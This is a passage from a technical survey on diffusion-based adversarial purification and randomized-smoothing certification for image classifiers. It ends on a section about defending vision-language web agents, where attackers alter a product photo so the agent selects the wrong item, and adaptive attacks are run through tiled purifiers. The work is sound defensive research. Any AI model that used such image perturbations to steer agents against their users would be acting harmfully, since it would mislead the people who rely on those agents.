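The ideal model is more likely to output natural images close to its input. If the attacker moves $x$, other natural images become more likely, and the classifier may get some of those wrong. An attack could therefore succeed without leaving the natural distribution, like the on-manifold adversarial examples that broke Defense-GAN. The accuracy figures do not distinguish between these explanations because they depend only on the final label.

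The theorem also doesn't settle the dispute with DiffHammer, although Kassis and colleagues use it that way. When gradients from different purification runs conflict, following their average may still lead to a poor local maximum. The majority-vote results from Kassis and colleagues are a better argument against DiffHammer.

### Telling the attacker the random draws

In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested how much protection remains when the attacker knows the noise the purifier will use. This could happen if the attacker learns the seed, the starting number a computer uses to generate pseudo-random numbers.

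They compared two purifiers that follow DiffPure's recipe. One uses DDPM, the diffusion process of Ho and colleagues, and adds noise both to the input and during the reverse steps. The other uses DDIM, a variant that adds noise only to the input and removes it deterministically. Under an ordinary white-box attack, accuracy was 47.27% with DDPM and 42.19% with DDIM.

When the attacker knew only the noise added to the input, the DDIM version lost almost all its robustness, but the DDPM version kept much of it. The DDPM version lost most of its robustness only when the attacker also knew the noise in the reverse steps. If adding noise to the input were enough to remove the attack's effect, as Nie and colleagues had suggested, knowing the noise should have made little difference. Liu and colleagues conclude that diffusion purifiers rely mainly on randomness to avoid the most effective attack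 direction. They also found that the loss rises steeply along the direction that an attacker who knows all the noise would choose, but only moderately along the direction that EOT finds.

Kassis and colleagues quote 62.11% as Liu and colleagues' result for DiffPure, but in Liu's tables that figure is for a version with a retrained diffusion model. For the original DiffPure, Liu and colleagues measured 55.96% with 20 attack steps and 48.93% with 200, close to the results that other groups obtained with exact gradients.

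Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, ran a similar test with a DDPM purifier on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under PGD was 71.9% with fresh noise and 23.7% when the attack and the test used the same fixed noise. Perturbations made for one fixed noise draw rarely worked on another, where accuracy was 77.4%.

Lucas and colleagues had found a much smaller effect. Under attack, DiffPure was 88% accurate with random noise and 67% accurate with fixed noise, and they concluded that most of its robustness came from the denoising. But 88% is almost DiffPure's clean accuracy, so the attack was very weak. They also describe the noise added to the input as DiffPure's only random component, so they may have fixed only that noise and left the noise in the reverse steps random. If so, the purifier was still partly unpredictable when its accuracy was measured at 67%.

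### Purification as compression

With fixed noise, the DDPM purifier still kept 23.7% accuracy at a budget that reduces an ordinary classifier to 0%. Liu and Wei looked for the source of this remaining protection.

Purification moved attacked images further from the clean originals instead of restoring them. On CIFAR-10, the average $\ell_2$ distance from the clean images rose from 1.08 to 3.64, and a measure of structural similarity fell from 0.965 to 0.796. The same happened with DDIM, on ImageNet, and when random noise replaced the attack. Purification did bring the distribution of attacked images closer to that of clean images, but across purifiers this closeness did not reliably predict robustness.

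Most of the movement comes from the purifier's own noise. Liu and Wei took many slightly altered copies of an image, at an average distance of 1.00 from their centre. When they purified all the copies with the same noise, this distance shrank to 0.24. When the noise varied, it grew to 3.28. For a fixed draw $r$, the purifier therefore moves the whole neighbourhood to a new place and shrinks it:

$$g_r(x_0 + \eta) \approx g_r(x_0) + J_{g_r}(x_0)\,\eta$$

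The first term on the right is the purified clean image, and the second is what remains of the perturbation $\eta$. The compression rate is the length of the remaining perturbation divided by the length of $\eta$.

A rate of 0.231 reduces a budget of 8/255 to about 1.8/255, so the defended system should be about as robust as the classifier without purification is at that smaller budget. Liu and Wei tested this prediction on three purifiers with fixed noise.

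| Purifier | Compression rate | Predicted robust accuracy (%) | Measured robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 0.231 | 26.0 | 23.7 |
| DDPM, reverse steps only | 0.195 | 40.9 | 34.9 |
| DDIM | 0.281 | 10.6 | 10.9 |

The predictions are good, considering they require no attack on the purifier. They are too high for two of the three, probably because the compression rate is an average over random perturbations, while an attacker looks for the directions that shrink least. In the paper's mathematical model, the purifier strongly shrinks changes that lead away from natural images but mostly preserves changes from one natural image to another, which an attack can use.

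The account is less well supported on ImageNet. It predicts an accuracy of 42.2% for a DDPM purifier, but Liu and Wei leave testing that prediction to future work. When they fixed the noise of an ImageNet purifier in a separate experiment, accuracy fell to 29.5% under BPDA alone, which is usually a weak attack. Clean accuracy differs by about five points between the two cases, so the settings may not have been the same.

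### Does secret randomness count as robustness?

Liu and Wei call only the fixed-noise accuracy genuine and describe the rest as gradient masking. They argue that EOT is a transfer attack, because it optimizes against the average of many purifications and is then tested on a single new one. On average, EOT's perturbations had a correlation of only 0.17 with those of an attacker who knew the noise.

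There is a good reply to this. A white-box attacker cannot predict the draw, so fresh noise works like the secret key that Kerckhoffs' principle allows. The attacker has to choose one perturbation $\delta$ before seeing the noise and can at best reach a success rate of

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \; \Pr_r\big[f(g_r(x+\delta)) \ne y\big]$$

A better gradient cannot overcome this limit. A perturbation that works only for one unknown draw does not help this attacker, so failing to find it is not gradient masking. Some of the gap between fresh and fixed noise would therefore remain even with a perfect search.

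The size of that part is unknown, but it is smaller than the 48-point gap between 71.9% and 23.7%. The 71.9% figure came from an attack that did not average over draws. Liu and colleagues attacked a very similar DDPM purifier with 200 steps and 20 draws per step and reduced accuracy to 41.02%, which narrows the gap to about 17 points. A better search might narrow it further.

This also casts doubt on some proposed improvements. Liu and colleagues suggest adding more randomness to make the attacker's gradients more variable. That may reduce what the best possible attack can achieve, but it also makes that attack harder to find, and measured accuracy would rise in either case. Sitawarin and colleagues' random transformations looked strong because the search was hard, until a less noisy attack broke them. Kassis and colleagues suggest a purifier with private random dynamics, and warn that its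 designers must avoid gradient masking. Under Kerckhoffs' principle, such a purifier could keep its random draws secret but not its design.

The comparison with a cryptographic key is also limited, because guessing a good key takes an astronomical number of attempts, whereas an attacker facing DiffPure often gets a favourable draw within ten. Fresh noise therefore protects a system that accepts each image only once and uses an unpredictable random generator. A spam filter cannot limit senders to one attempt. If an image fools it on 1% of runs, a spammer who sends that image 100 times has a 63% chance of getting it through at least once.

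## Certified robustness from diffusion denoisers

Robust accuracy measured under attack is only an upper bound on true robustness, while certified accuracy is a lower bound. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a system labels correctly and for which a proof rules out any successful attack within a stated distance. Diffusion models can raise it too, in a system much like DiffPure but with a vote over many purifications.

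### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier $f$ and build a new one, $g$. It returns the label that $f$ gives most often to copies of the image with added Gaussian noise:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr\big[f(x+\eta)=c\big], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Suppose $f$ gives the most common label with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up with probability $p_B$. Then no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

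$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can change the answer of $g$. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, 90% of a bell curve lies below 1.28 standard deviations, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) = 1.28$. In practice, evaluators estimate only $p_A$ and assume that all other votes go to a single rival. The formula then becomes $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With noise of 0.25 and a top-class probability of 0.9, the radius is $0.25 \times 1.28 = 0.32$.

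The proof considers the worst classifier that fits the known facts. A perturbation $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. If $f$ gives the top label to 90% of the original cloud, the arrangement that helps the attacker most puts the other 10% behind a flat boundary, directly in the path of the move. The boundary lies 1.28 standard deviations from the centre of the original cloud. After the move, the top label's share is still at least

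$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

A perturbation of length 0.2 lowers the label's probability from 90% to no less than 68%, so the label remains the most likely. At length 0.32 the bound reaches 50%, and the label is no longer guaranteed. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

For a neural network, $p_A$ has to be estimated by sampling. Cohen and colleagues classify 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label, then 100,000 more to find a lower bound on $p_A$ that is wrong at most 0.1% of the time. If 90% of the 100,000 copies get that label, the bound is about 0.897, and the radius shrinks only from 0.320 to 0.316. The number of samples also limits the radius they can prove to about $3.8\sigma$, even if all 100,000 copies get the same label.

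Returning a label without a certificate takes far fewer copies. With 100 copies, a prediction on ImageNet took 0.15 seconds, compared with 110 seconds for a certificate. The system abstains when the vote is too close, which happened for 12% of unaltered images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. The guarantee rules out a wrong label, but an attacker can still make the system abstain by making the vote nearly even.

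### A denoiser in front of the classifier

Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, which leaves $p_A$ low and the radius tiny. Cohen and colleagues trained their classifiers on noisy images, but this gives up the main practical advantage of a preprocessor, which is that it works with an existing classifier. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, kept the existing classifier and cleaned each noisy copy with a denoiser $D$ before classifying it, so the vote was over $f(D(x+\eta))$. For a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet, this raised certified accuracy at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5 from 4% to 33%, or to 31% when they trained the denoiser without access to the classifier. They also applied the method to commercial image-recognition services from Google, Amazon and others, whose networks they could not inspect.

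The denoiser only has to remove the Gaussian noise that the defender chose and added, whose distribution is known exactly, and not the perturbation that the attacker chose. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) describes denoised smoothing as removing the adversarial perturbation directly, but Salman and colleagues explicitly do not require this of their denoisers.

### One step with off-the-shelf models

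Salman and colleagues trained a separate denoiser for each noise level. A diffusion model already covers all levels because it is trained to recover images from Gaussian noise of every strength. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) therefore combined existing diffusion models with existing classifiers without any further training.

They only had to match the two kinds of noise. Smoothing adds noise to the image at full strength, while a diffusion model expects an image that has also shrunk by a factor of $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$. They multiply the noisy image by this factor and choose the step $t$ at which

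$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}$$

after allowing for the model's range of pixel values. The network then predicts the noise once, and subtracting it gives an estimate of the clean image in a single step.

On ImageNet, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 71.1%, compared with 57% for the best earlier method. At radius 3.0 it was 13.1%, lower than several earlier methods achieved. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 76.7% at radius 0.25, 63.0% at 0.5 and 32.1% at 1.0.

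Part of the gain came from using strong classifiers. The ImageNet classifier was 88.6% accurate on clean images. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with a smaller classifier that was 81.35% accurate and reported 61.0% certified accuracy at 0.5. On CIFAR-10, a WideResNet-28-10 trained on that dataset alone reached 55.7% at 0.5. Briefly retraining it on denoised images raised this to 63.8%.

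Carlini and colleagues found that one denoising step worked better than the full reverse process. The full process produces sharper images, but it adds fresh noise at each step and fills in details that may belong to another class. A deterministic 18-step sampler, which adds no new noise, did better than the single step, raising the WideResNet's accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8% at $\sigma=1.0$. In DiffPure, fresh noise during the reverse steps made attacks harder to find. That difficulty does not improve a certificate, and every error the noise causes lowers $p_A$.

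Training a denoiser on many noise levels also helped, even when it was used at only one. Classification accuracy on images with noise at $\sigma=0.5$ was 72.3% with the standard diffusion model and 60.1% with one trained only at that noise level.

### More votes and better-matched classifiers

*DensePure* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) returned to the full reverse process and handled its randomness by voting. It denoises each noisy copy $K$ times, classifies the $K$ results and takes the most frequent label as that copy's vote. Smoothing then counts the votes across all copies. In the tests by Lei and colleagues, $K=5$ gave 64.6% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5, against 61.0% for the single step. At radius 1.0 the single step was better, with 41.4% against 38.4%. Certifying one image took over 52 minutes with DensePure and just under four with the single step. Xiao and colleagues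 name running time as a main limitation.

In *DiffSmooth*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) add a second, local round of smoothing after purification and use classifiers trained to tolerate noise. They reported 53.0% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1.5, up from 36.0%. Lei and colleagues measured at most 28.2% with a different classifier, so the result seems to depend heavily on the classifier or other settings.

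The strongest recent results come from fitting the classifier to the denoiser's mistakes. If $\epsilon$ is the true noise and $\epsilon_\theta$ the network's estimate, single-step denoising returns

$$\hat{x} = x + \sigma\,(\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta)$$

so any error in the estimate stays in the picture, multiplied by the noise level. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, search for noise that makes the classifier fail after denoising and train the classifier on the results. This resembles adversarial training, except that the search changes the noise. On CIFAR-10 they certified 62.8% at radius 0.5 and 46.6% at 1.0, compared with 57.0% and 42.8% after training on ordinary denoised images.

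Lei and colleagues merged the denoiser and classifier into one network, trained to give similar internal representations to the same image at neighbouring noise levels. The medium-sized of their three models certifies an ImageNet image in six seconds using 10,000 noisy copies. However, the merged network is not a preprocessor that can be added to an existing classifier.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) varies the noise level from image to image, because stronger noise can certify larger radii but lowers accuracy. The paper shows that the noise level only has to be constant within the certified radius around an image, whereas the usual proof requires it to be the same everywhere. One smoothed network picks the noise level, a second labels the image, and the final radius is the smaller of the two networks' radii.

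The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet. Each column uses the best noise level for methods that have several.

| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, classifier trained on noise | 49.0 | 37.0 | 29.0 | 19.0 |
| Salman and colleagues, custom denoiser | 33.0 | 14.0 | 6.0 | not reported |
| Carlini and colleagues, one diffusion step | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 |
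| DensePure, rerun by Lei and colleagues | 64.6 | 38.4 | 23.0 | 18.4 |
| Lei and colleagues, merged network | 64.0 | 51.2 | 40.0 | 32.6 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 |
| Sun and colleagues | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

Hedayatnia and colleagues report the highest figures, but they tested only 100 ImageNet images, which gives a standard error of four to five percentage points. Their lead over Carlini and colleagues could be chance at radius 0.5, but it is too large to be chance at radius 1.5.

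### Why the guarantee survives an adaptive attacker

The theorem holds when $f$ is "any deterministic or random function", which includes a denoiser followed by a classifier. The proof covers the most harmful response that any function could have to the shifted noise, so a better attack cannot reduce the certified radius, even if the attacker knows every weight, computes exact gradients and steers the denoiser towards misleading images.

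The proof holds regardless of the denoiser's quality. With a poor denoiser, the classifier's predictions on the noisy copies disagree more often, so $p_A$ falls and the system certifies a smaller radius or abstains. This lowers certified accuracy but doesn't make any certificate false. The proof also doesn't require denoising to bring images closer to the originals, which Liu and Wei found diffusion purifiers don't do.

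DiffPure also begins by adding Gaussian noise, and everything after that counts as a random function. The same theorem would therefore cover DiffPure if its prediction were decided by a vote over enough runs, but only at small radii. Its noise on CIFAR-10 has a standard deviation of about 0.17 relative to the image, so even 100,000 unanimous runs would certify a radius of about 0.65. An attack at 8/255 can move the image by 1.74. At that distance, DiffPure depends on the reverse process to remove the perturbation. Nobody had proved that it does, and stronger attacks showed that it often fails.

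The certificate requires noise that the attacker cannot predict, because an attacker who knew all the draws in advance could fit a perturbation to them. Sampling also leaves a small chance that the certificate is wrong, which *LipNeXt* (2026), a paper on deterministic certificates, considers unacceptable for security-critical uses. The usual limit on this chance is 0.1%, and an attacker gets a new chance each time they resubmit an image. *LipNeXt* adds that reducing the error rate takes many more samples. However, if all 100,000 noisy copies receive the same label, lowering the limit to one in a million reduces the largest certifiable radius only from about $3.8\sigma$ to $3.6\sigma$.

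### Thousands of runs and small radii

Carlini and colleagues' system processes 825 noisy copies of CIFAR-10 images per second on one graphics card, so certifying an image with 100,000 copies takes about two minutes, and certifying all 10,000 test images takes two weeks. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification nearly ten times as fast. Its method replaces much of the sampling with a locally linear model of the network, an approximation that Cohen and colleagues' proof does not rely on.

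The small radii are a more serious limit. An $\ell_\infty$ attack may change all $d$ values of an image by $\epsilon$, so an $\ell_2$ certificate covers the whole budget only if its radius is at least

$$\epsilon\sqrt{d}$$

A perturbation within an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 can have an $\ell_2$ norm of up to 1.74. For a budget of 4/255 on an ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the maximum is $0.0157 \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 6.1$. The ImageNet radius of 0.5 allows every value to change by only 0.33/255, a third of the smallest step in an 8-bit image. It also covers some changes that exceed these $\ell_\infty$ budgets, such as changing a single value by almost 0.5.

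For an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy comes close to DiffPure's measured robust accuracy. Carlini and colleagues certified 63.8% with the retrained WideResNet-28-10. Du and colleagues measured 70.00% for DiffPure with the same type of classifier, using exact gradients and one purification per image. The systems differ, but 63.8% is a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas a stronger attack within the same budget could reduce the 70.00% figure.

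Few images can be certified at the usual $\ell_\infty$ budgets. Sun and colleagues certified 8.83% of CIFAR-10 images at an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.75, just enough to cover an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. With weaker noise, a radius this large requires an impractical number of samples. At $\sigma=0.25$, certifying a radius of 1.74 would take about four trillion noisy copies, all with the same label. On ImageNet, even $\sigma=1.0$ and 100,000 unanimous copies give a radius of only 3.8, so none of the methods in the table could certify any image at 4/255 with the noise levels they used. Kassis and colleagues cite the small radii and the computation that sampling requires as reasons to study uncertified purifiers separately, since an attack can exceed the certified radius and still be invisible.

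## Redesigned diffusion purifiers for classifiers and web agents

Certified radii are too small to cover the usual attack budgets, so most researchers trying to repair diffusion purification still measure robustness by running attacks. Some have trained the diffusion model on attacked images, and others have changed how the purifier adds and removes noise. Most recently, researchers have put purifiers in front of AI agents that read web pages.

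### Training the purifier on attacks

DiffPure's diffusion model trained only on noised clean images, but in use it receives noised images that still carry the attack. Li and colleagues, whose exact-gradient attack lowered DiffPure's accuracy to 45.83%, therefore retrained the model to lead from noised attacked images back to clean ones. They call the result the adversarial diffusion bridge model (ADBM). If $x_0$ is the clean image, $\epsilon$ the Gaussian noise and $\epsilon_a$ the adversarial perturbation, the network trains on

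$$x_t^d = \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\big(\epsilon + c_t\,\epsilon_a\big) + \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0, \qquad c_t = \frac{\bar\alpha_T}{1-\bar\alpha_T}\sqrt{\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

At the last noising step $T$, the total weight on $\epsilon_a$ works out at $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}$, the same as the weight on the image, so the perturbation is there in full. At step 0 its weight is zero. The loss is

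$$\big\|\,\epsilon + c_t\,\epsilon_a - \epsilon_\theta(x_t^d, t)\big\|^2$$

This loss trains the network to predict the Gaussian noise plus a share of the perturbation, so subtracting the prediction removes both. When there is no perturbation, the loss reduces to the ordinary diffusion loss.

To produce $\epsilon_a$, Li and colleagues run three steps of PGD at 8/255 through the denoiser and a classifier with fixed weights. They keep the noise and the time step fixed while crafting each perturbation, because redrawing them would require EOT. Leaving out the classifier, or redrawing either the noise or the time step, cuts the average gain over DiffPure from 4.4 points to about one.

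According to a theorem in the same paper, a single denoising step would return the clean image exactly if the training loss fell to zero. But the loss cannot fall to zero, because several clean images could have produced the same noisy one.

Liu and colleagues developed a similar method, adversarial denoising diffusion training. It alternates between making perturbations that fool a fixed classifier after denoising and training the diffusion model to undo them. Diffusion models expect Gaussian noise, so the method first reshapes each perturbation $\delta$. It draws as many Gaussian values as $\delta$ has entries, sorts both sets, and replaces each entry of $\delta$ with the Gaussian value of the same rank. The result, $\epsilon_\delta$, keeps the pattern of high and low values but has the distribution of Gaussian noise. The training input is

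$$x_t' = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\Big(\sqrt{1-\lambda_t^2}\;\epsilon + \lambda_t\,\epsilon_\delta\Big)$$

and the network minimizes

$$\frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\;\big\|x_0 - P_\theta(x_t', t)\big\|^2$$

where $P_\theta$ is the image it recovers in one step. The weight $\lambda_t$ is normally $0.03\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t/(1-\bar\alpha_t)}$. Relative to the image, the perturbation then has a standard deviation of about 4 of 256 levels.

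Both groups tested the old and new purifiers on CIFAR-10 with the same PGD attack, using 200 steps and 20 draws per step at 8/255. With the same fast five-step sampler, accuracy under attack was 42.2% for DiffPure and 47.7% for ADBM. Liu and colleagues' training raised DiffPure's accuracy under attack from 48.93% to 55.76%. Clean accuracy changed by less than a percentage point in both cases. When Liu and colleagues compared types of training on one purifier, the gain came from perturbations aimed at the classifier. Extra training on clean images did not help, and neither did perturbations that only distorted the denoised image.

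On full ImageNet the gain almost disappeared. Liu and colleagues measured 35.31% before their training and 35.83% after it, a difference of about five images out of 1,024. They suggest that a larger model and more data might be needed, as with adversarial training.

These methods partly lose the original advantage of purification, which was that the defender need not guess the attack. Training the purifier now requires labelled images, a classifier and an attack, and ADBM also requires a perturbation budget. The protection still carries over to other attacks. ADBM was trained only on $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, yet its accuracy rose by 5.3 points under an $\ell_1$ attack, which limits the sum of all the changes, and by 2.5 points under an $\ell_2$ attack with a budget of 1. The most robust adversarially trained network in the comparison kept 70.7% accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attacks but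 only 8.5% under the $\ell_1$ attack and 29.0% under the $\ell_2$ attack, compared with 49.6% and 63.3% for ADBM. Both new purifiers also protect classifiers that were not used in their training, so the defender can still add them to an existing system.

### Adding more noise

Other designers kept the diffusion model's usual training and changed the sampling. In Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification*, the purifier estimates the clean image $\tilde{x}_0$ at each step and then adds entirely new noise:

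$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\tilde{x}_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\epsilon_t$$

Ordinary samplers reuse some or all of the noise already in the image. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy under PGD with EOT rose steadily as the share of new noise increased. They attribute this to the randomness, but accuracy would also rise if the attack were merely getting worse at finding adversarial examples.

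The noise-amplified diffusion defense (NADD), which Nguyen and colleagues published in January 2026, adds far more noise at the start. On CIFAR-10 the standard deviation is 16, on a scale where DiffPure's is about 0.34. Almost nothing of the picture survives this, so the purifier uses the input again on the way back. It picks a target $\bar{x}_0 = x_0 + u$, where $x_0$ now stands for the input and $u$ points in a random direction with a length between 0.75 and 1. At each step it averages the diffusion model's result with this target:

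$$\hat{x}_{t_i} = (1-w_i)\big[\hat{x}_{t_{i+1}} + (t_i - t_{i+1})\,\Phi\big] + w_i\,\bar{x}_0$$

Here $\Phi$ is the direction from the diffusion model, and $w_i$ is the strength of the correction. Nguyen and colleagues call this a ring proximity correction because the targets lie in a ring around the input. It is meant to keep the result close enough to the input to preserve its class without also copying the perturbation, which the guided purifier GDMP tends to copy. The corrections stop once the noise level falls to 0.585, and the remaining steps use the diffusion model alone.

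It is unclear from the published schedule how much the heavy noise contributes. With the CIFAR-10 settings, $w_i$ stays above 0.85 until the corrections stop, so each correction replaces at least 85% of the current image with the target. After a few corrections, almost none of the initial noise is left. The random shift $u$ is also small, at most about 0.018 per colour value. This suggests that much of the protection comes from the last, uncorrected steps, which is consistent with accuracy under attack being close to zero when the corrections never stopped. But Nguyen and colleagues also found that accuracy rose with the initial noise up to a level of 16, which this arithmetic doesn't explain.

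NADD takes fewer than 38 steps, so Nguyen and colleagues could compute full gradients. Under PGD with 200 steps and 20 draws per step, NADD's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 59.52% with a WideResNet-28-10, compared with 66.01% for an adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10. Under AutoAttack, NADD's accuracy was 71.09%, so AutoAttack was again much weaker than PGD against a randomized purifier.

This matters for the paper's claim of a "new robustness accuracy record", 44.23% on ImageNet at 4/255, because that figure comes from AutoAttack alone. It is also a record only among the methods in the paper's table. The best robust classifier in Räber and colleagues' tests kept 70.7% at the same budget, though under a different attack, PGD. The figures for rival purifiers come from earlier papers. The CIFAR-10 PGD results for DiffPure and for Lee and Kim's purifier used surrogate gradients, so they probably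 overstate those purifiers' robustness.

Nguyen and colleagues present purification as independent of the kind of attack, but they chose different stopping points for $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ attacks after testing against both. They leave attacks tailored to NADD's correction and noise to future work. NADD's main practical advance is speed. It takes 1.08 seconds per ImageNet image on one graphics card, compared with 4.13 for DiffPure and 46.98 for Lee and Kim's purifier.

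### A deterministic purifier

*PurSAMERE* (February 2026) goes the other way and removes the randomness. The paper's argument is that stochastic purifiers lose most of their robustness when the attacker knows the noise, so a purifier without secret noise should give more reliable results. Its method looks near the input for an image $x$ with a low expected reconstruction error:

$$R(x;\sigma) = \mathbb{E}_{\Xi}\Big[\big\|\Xi + \sigma\,s_\theta(x+\sigma\Xi;\sigma)\big\|^2\Big]$$

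In words, the purifier adds Gaussian noise $\sigma\Xi$ to $x$ and measures how badly a score network $s_\theta$ predicts that noise. For small $\sigma$ and $d$ pixel values,

$$R(x;\sigma) \approx d + \sigma^2\Big(\|s(x)\|^2 + 2\,\mathrm{tr}\,\nabla_x s(x)\Big)$$

The first term in the brackets is smallest where the score is zero. The second, the total curvature of the log probability, is most negative near a peak. Minimizing $R$ therefore favours peaks over the saddle points where ADP could stall.

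The search takes 232 steps at decreasing noise levels. At each step it also checks the worst point in a small neighbourhood, to avoid narrow dips caused only by errors in the score network. It approximates the average with four noise samples per level and reuses the same samples on every run. The defense also changes the classifier by training it on purified images.

At its strongest purification setting, PurSAMERE had 85.68% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was 84.17% under a grey-box attack that ran 20 steps of PGD on the classifier alone, and 69.08% under 20 steps of BPDA, which treated the purifier as the identity function in the backward pass. Under 200 steps of BPDA, accuracy was 67.9% on 1,000 images. A milder setting had 91.18% clean accuracy but only 48.17% under 20 steps of BPDA.

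Nobody has reported an exact-gradient attack on PurSAMERE. The purifier's iterative optimization and clipping have derivatives almost everywhere, and checkpointing would keep memory use manageable, although the paper says these operations make the purifier not readily differentiable. The closest precedent is the smooth energy-based purifier, which also follows a network's gradients. Its accuracy fell from 49.80% under identity BPDA to 6.08% under exact gradients.

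The PurSAMERE paper compares its 67.9% with 47.7% for ADBM and 42.2% for DiffPure, labelling all three as BPDA results. However, Li and colleagues had measured the ADBM and DiffPure figures with exact gradients. Under BPDA, DiffPure scored 81.40%. The comparison therefore gives no evidence that PurSAMERE is more robust than either. Its determinism is still useful to evaluators, who don't need EOT or repeated runs.

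The table shows the CIFAR-10 results at 8/255. Each attack took 200 steps, and the attacks on the three random purifiers averaged 20 draws per step.

| Purifier | Classifier | Gradient | No attack (%) | Under attack (%) | DiffPure, same attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADBM | 70-16 | Exact | 91.9 | 47.7 | 42.2 |
| DiffPure with adversarial denoising training | 28-10 | Checkpointed | 89.9 | 55.8 | 48.9 |
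| NADD | 28-10 | Exact | 90.2 | 59.5 | not run |
| PurSAMERE | 28-10, retrained | Identity BPDA | 84.6 | 67.9 | not run |

### Purifiers for agents that read web pages

A vision-language model takes both pictures and text as input, so an agent built on one can read a screenshot and act on it. Anyone who supplies a picture to a web page can therefore attack the agent. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, November 2026) tested diffusion purifiers in this setting. Earlier tests on web agents had covered only simple transformations such as JPEG compression, blur and noise.

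Their agent uses Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, and has two tasks. In one, it answers questions from the TextVQA dataset about photographs that contain text. In the other, it sees a 960-by-540-pixel shop page with five products and has to pick the one the user asked for. The attacker alters the photo of one wrong product so that the agent picks it instead.

The perturbation budget is the usual 8/255 for the text task and 64/255 for the shop. People can see changes of the larger size, but two annotators still recognized the products as well as before. Lin and colleagues chose the larger budget because websites shrink and compress the images they receive. They optimized some attacks to survive this processing by averaging over random compression, rescaling, noise and blur.

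The first problem is resolution, because the diffusion model works on squares of 256 by 256 pixels. Existing purifiers usually resize the whole input to fit. On a page 960 pixels wide, this shrinks an 8-pixel-wide letter to about 2 pixels. Resizing lowered the agent's clean accuracy on TextVQA by 35.7 points, and by 58.8 points with a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

The alternative is to cut the input into overlapping tiles of 256 by 256 pixels, purify each at full resolution and blend the edges. With tiling and the same purifier, the agent lost only 4.0 points when it took the most common answer from 20 purifications. It lost 10.8 points when it averaged the scores of four, so the way an agent combines the runs also matters. Tiling also takes more computation. A purifier with 200 denoising steps needed 45.57 seconds for one run on a shop page, while a four-step version took 1.05 seconds and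 was about as accurate.

That four-step purifier, DC-4, is a version of Divide-and-Conquer, a method that adds more noise to the parts of an image that an attention map marks as important. Lin and colleagues compared it with simple transformations that reduced clean accuracy no more than DC-4 did. Against attackers unaware of the defense, DC-4 kept 87.5% accuracy on 60 shop pages, while the best simple transformation, JPEG at quality 60, kept 40.0%. On 273 new pages, the figures were 83.2% and 44.0%.

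Without the attention map, accuracy under attack was 84.2%, within sampling error of the result with it. Sample-specific noise injection (SSNI), which estimates how much noise each input needs, reached 56.7%, compared with 75.0% for a fixed noise level that reduced accuracy on clean inputs by the same amount. SSNI's estimate hardly changed when the attacker used smooth, low-frequency perturbations, which look like ordinary image content. DiffCAP, a purifier designed for vision-language models, reached only 30.0%.

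Restricting purification to the important parts of the page doesn't preserve accuracy either. When Lin and colleagues purified only the product photos, accuracy on clean inputs fell as much as when they purified the whole page. The agent relies on the same photos that the attacker changes and the purifier can damage. Text presents a similar problem. Attacks confined to the letters in a photograph succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 5% for attacks on an equal area elsewhere.

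### Attacks through the tiles

The adaptive attack uses checkpointing to compute exact gradients through every denoising step and every tile over the altered photo. It runs for 60 steps and averages over two noise draws at each. Only the JPEG defense requires BPDA. In the table, "clean cost" is the drop in accuracy on unaltered pages, and "DC-4, more noise" raises the noise level outside the attention map from 0.2 to 0.3.

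| Defense on shop pages, 64/255 | Clean cost (points) | Attacker unaware of defense (%) | Adaptive attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0 | 8.3 |
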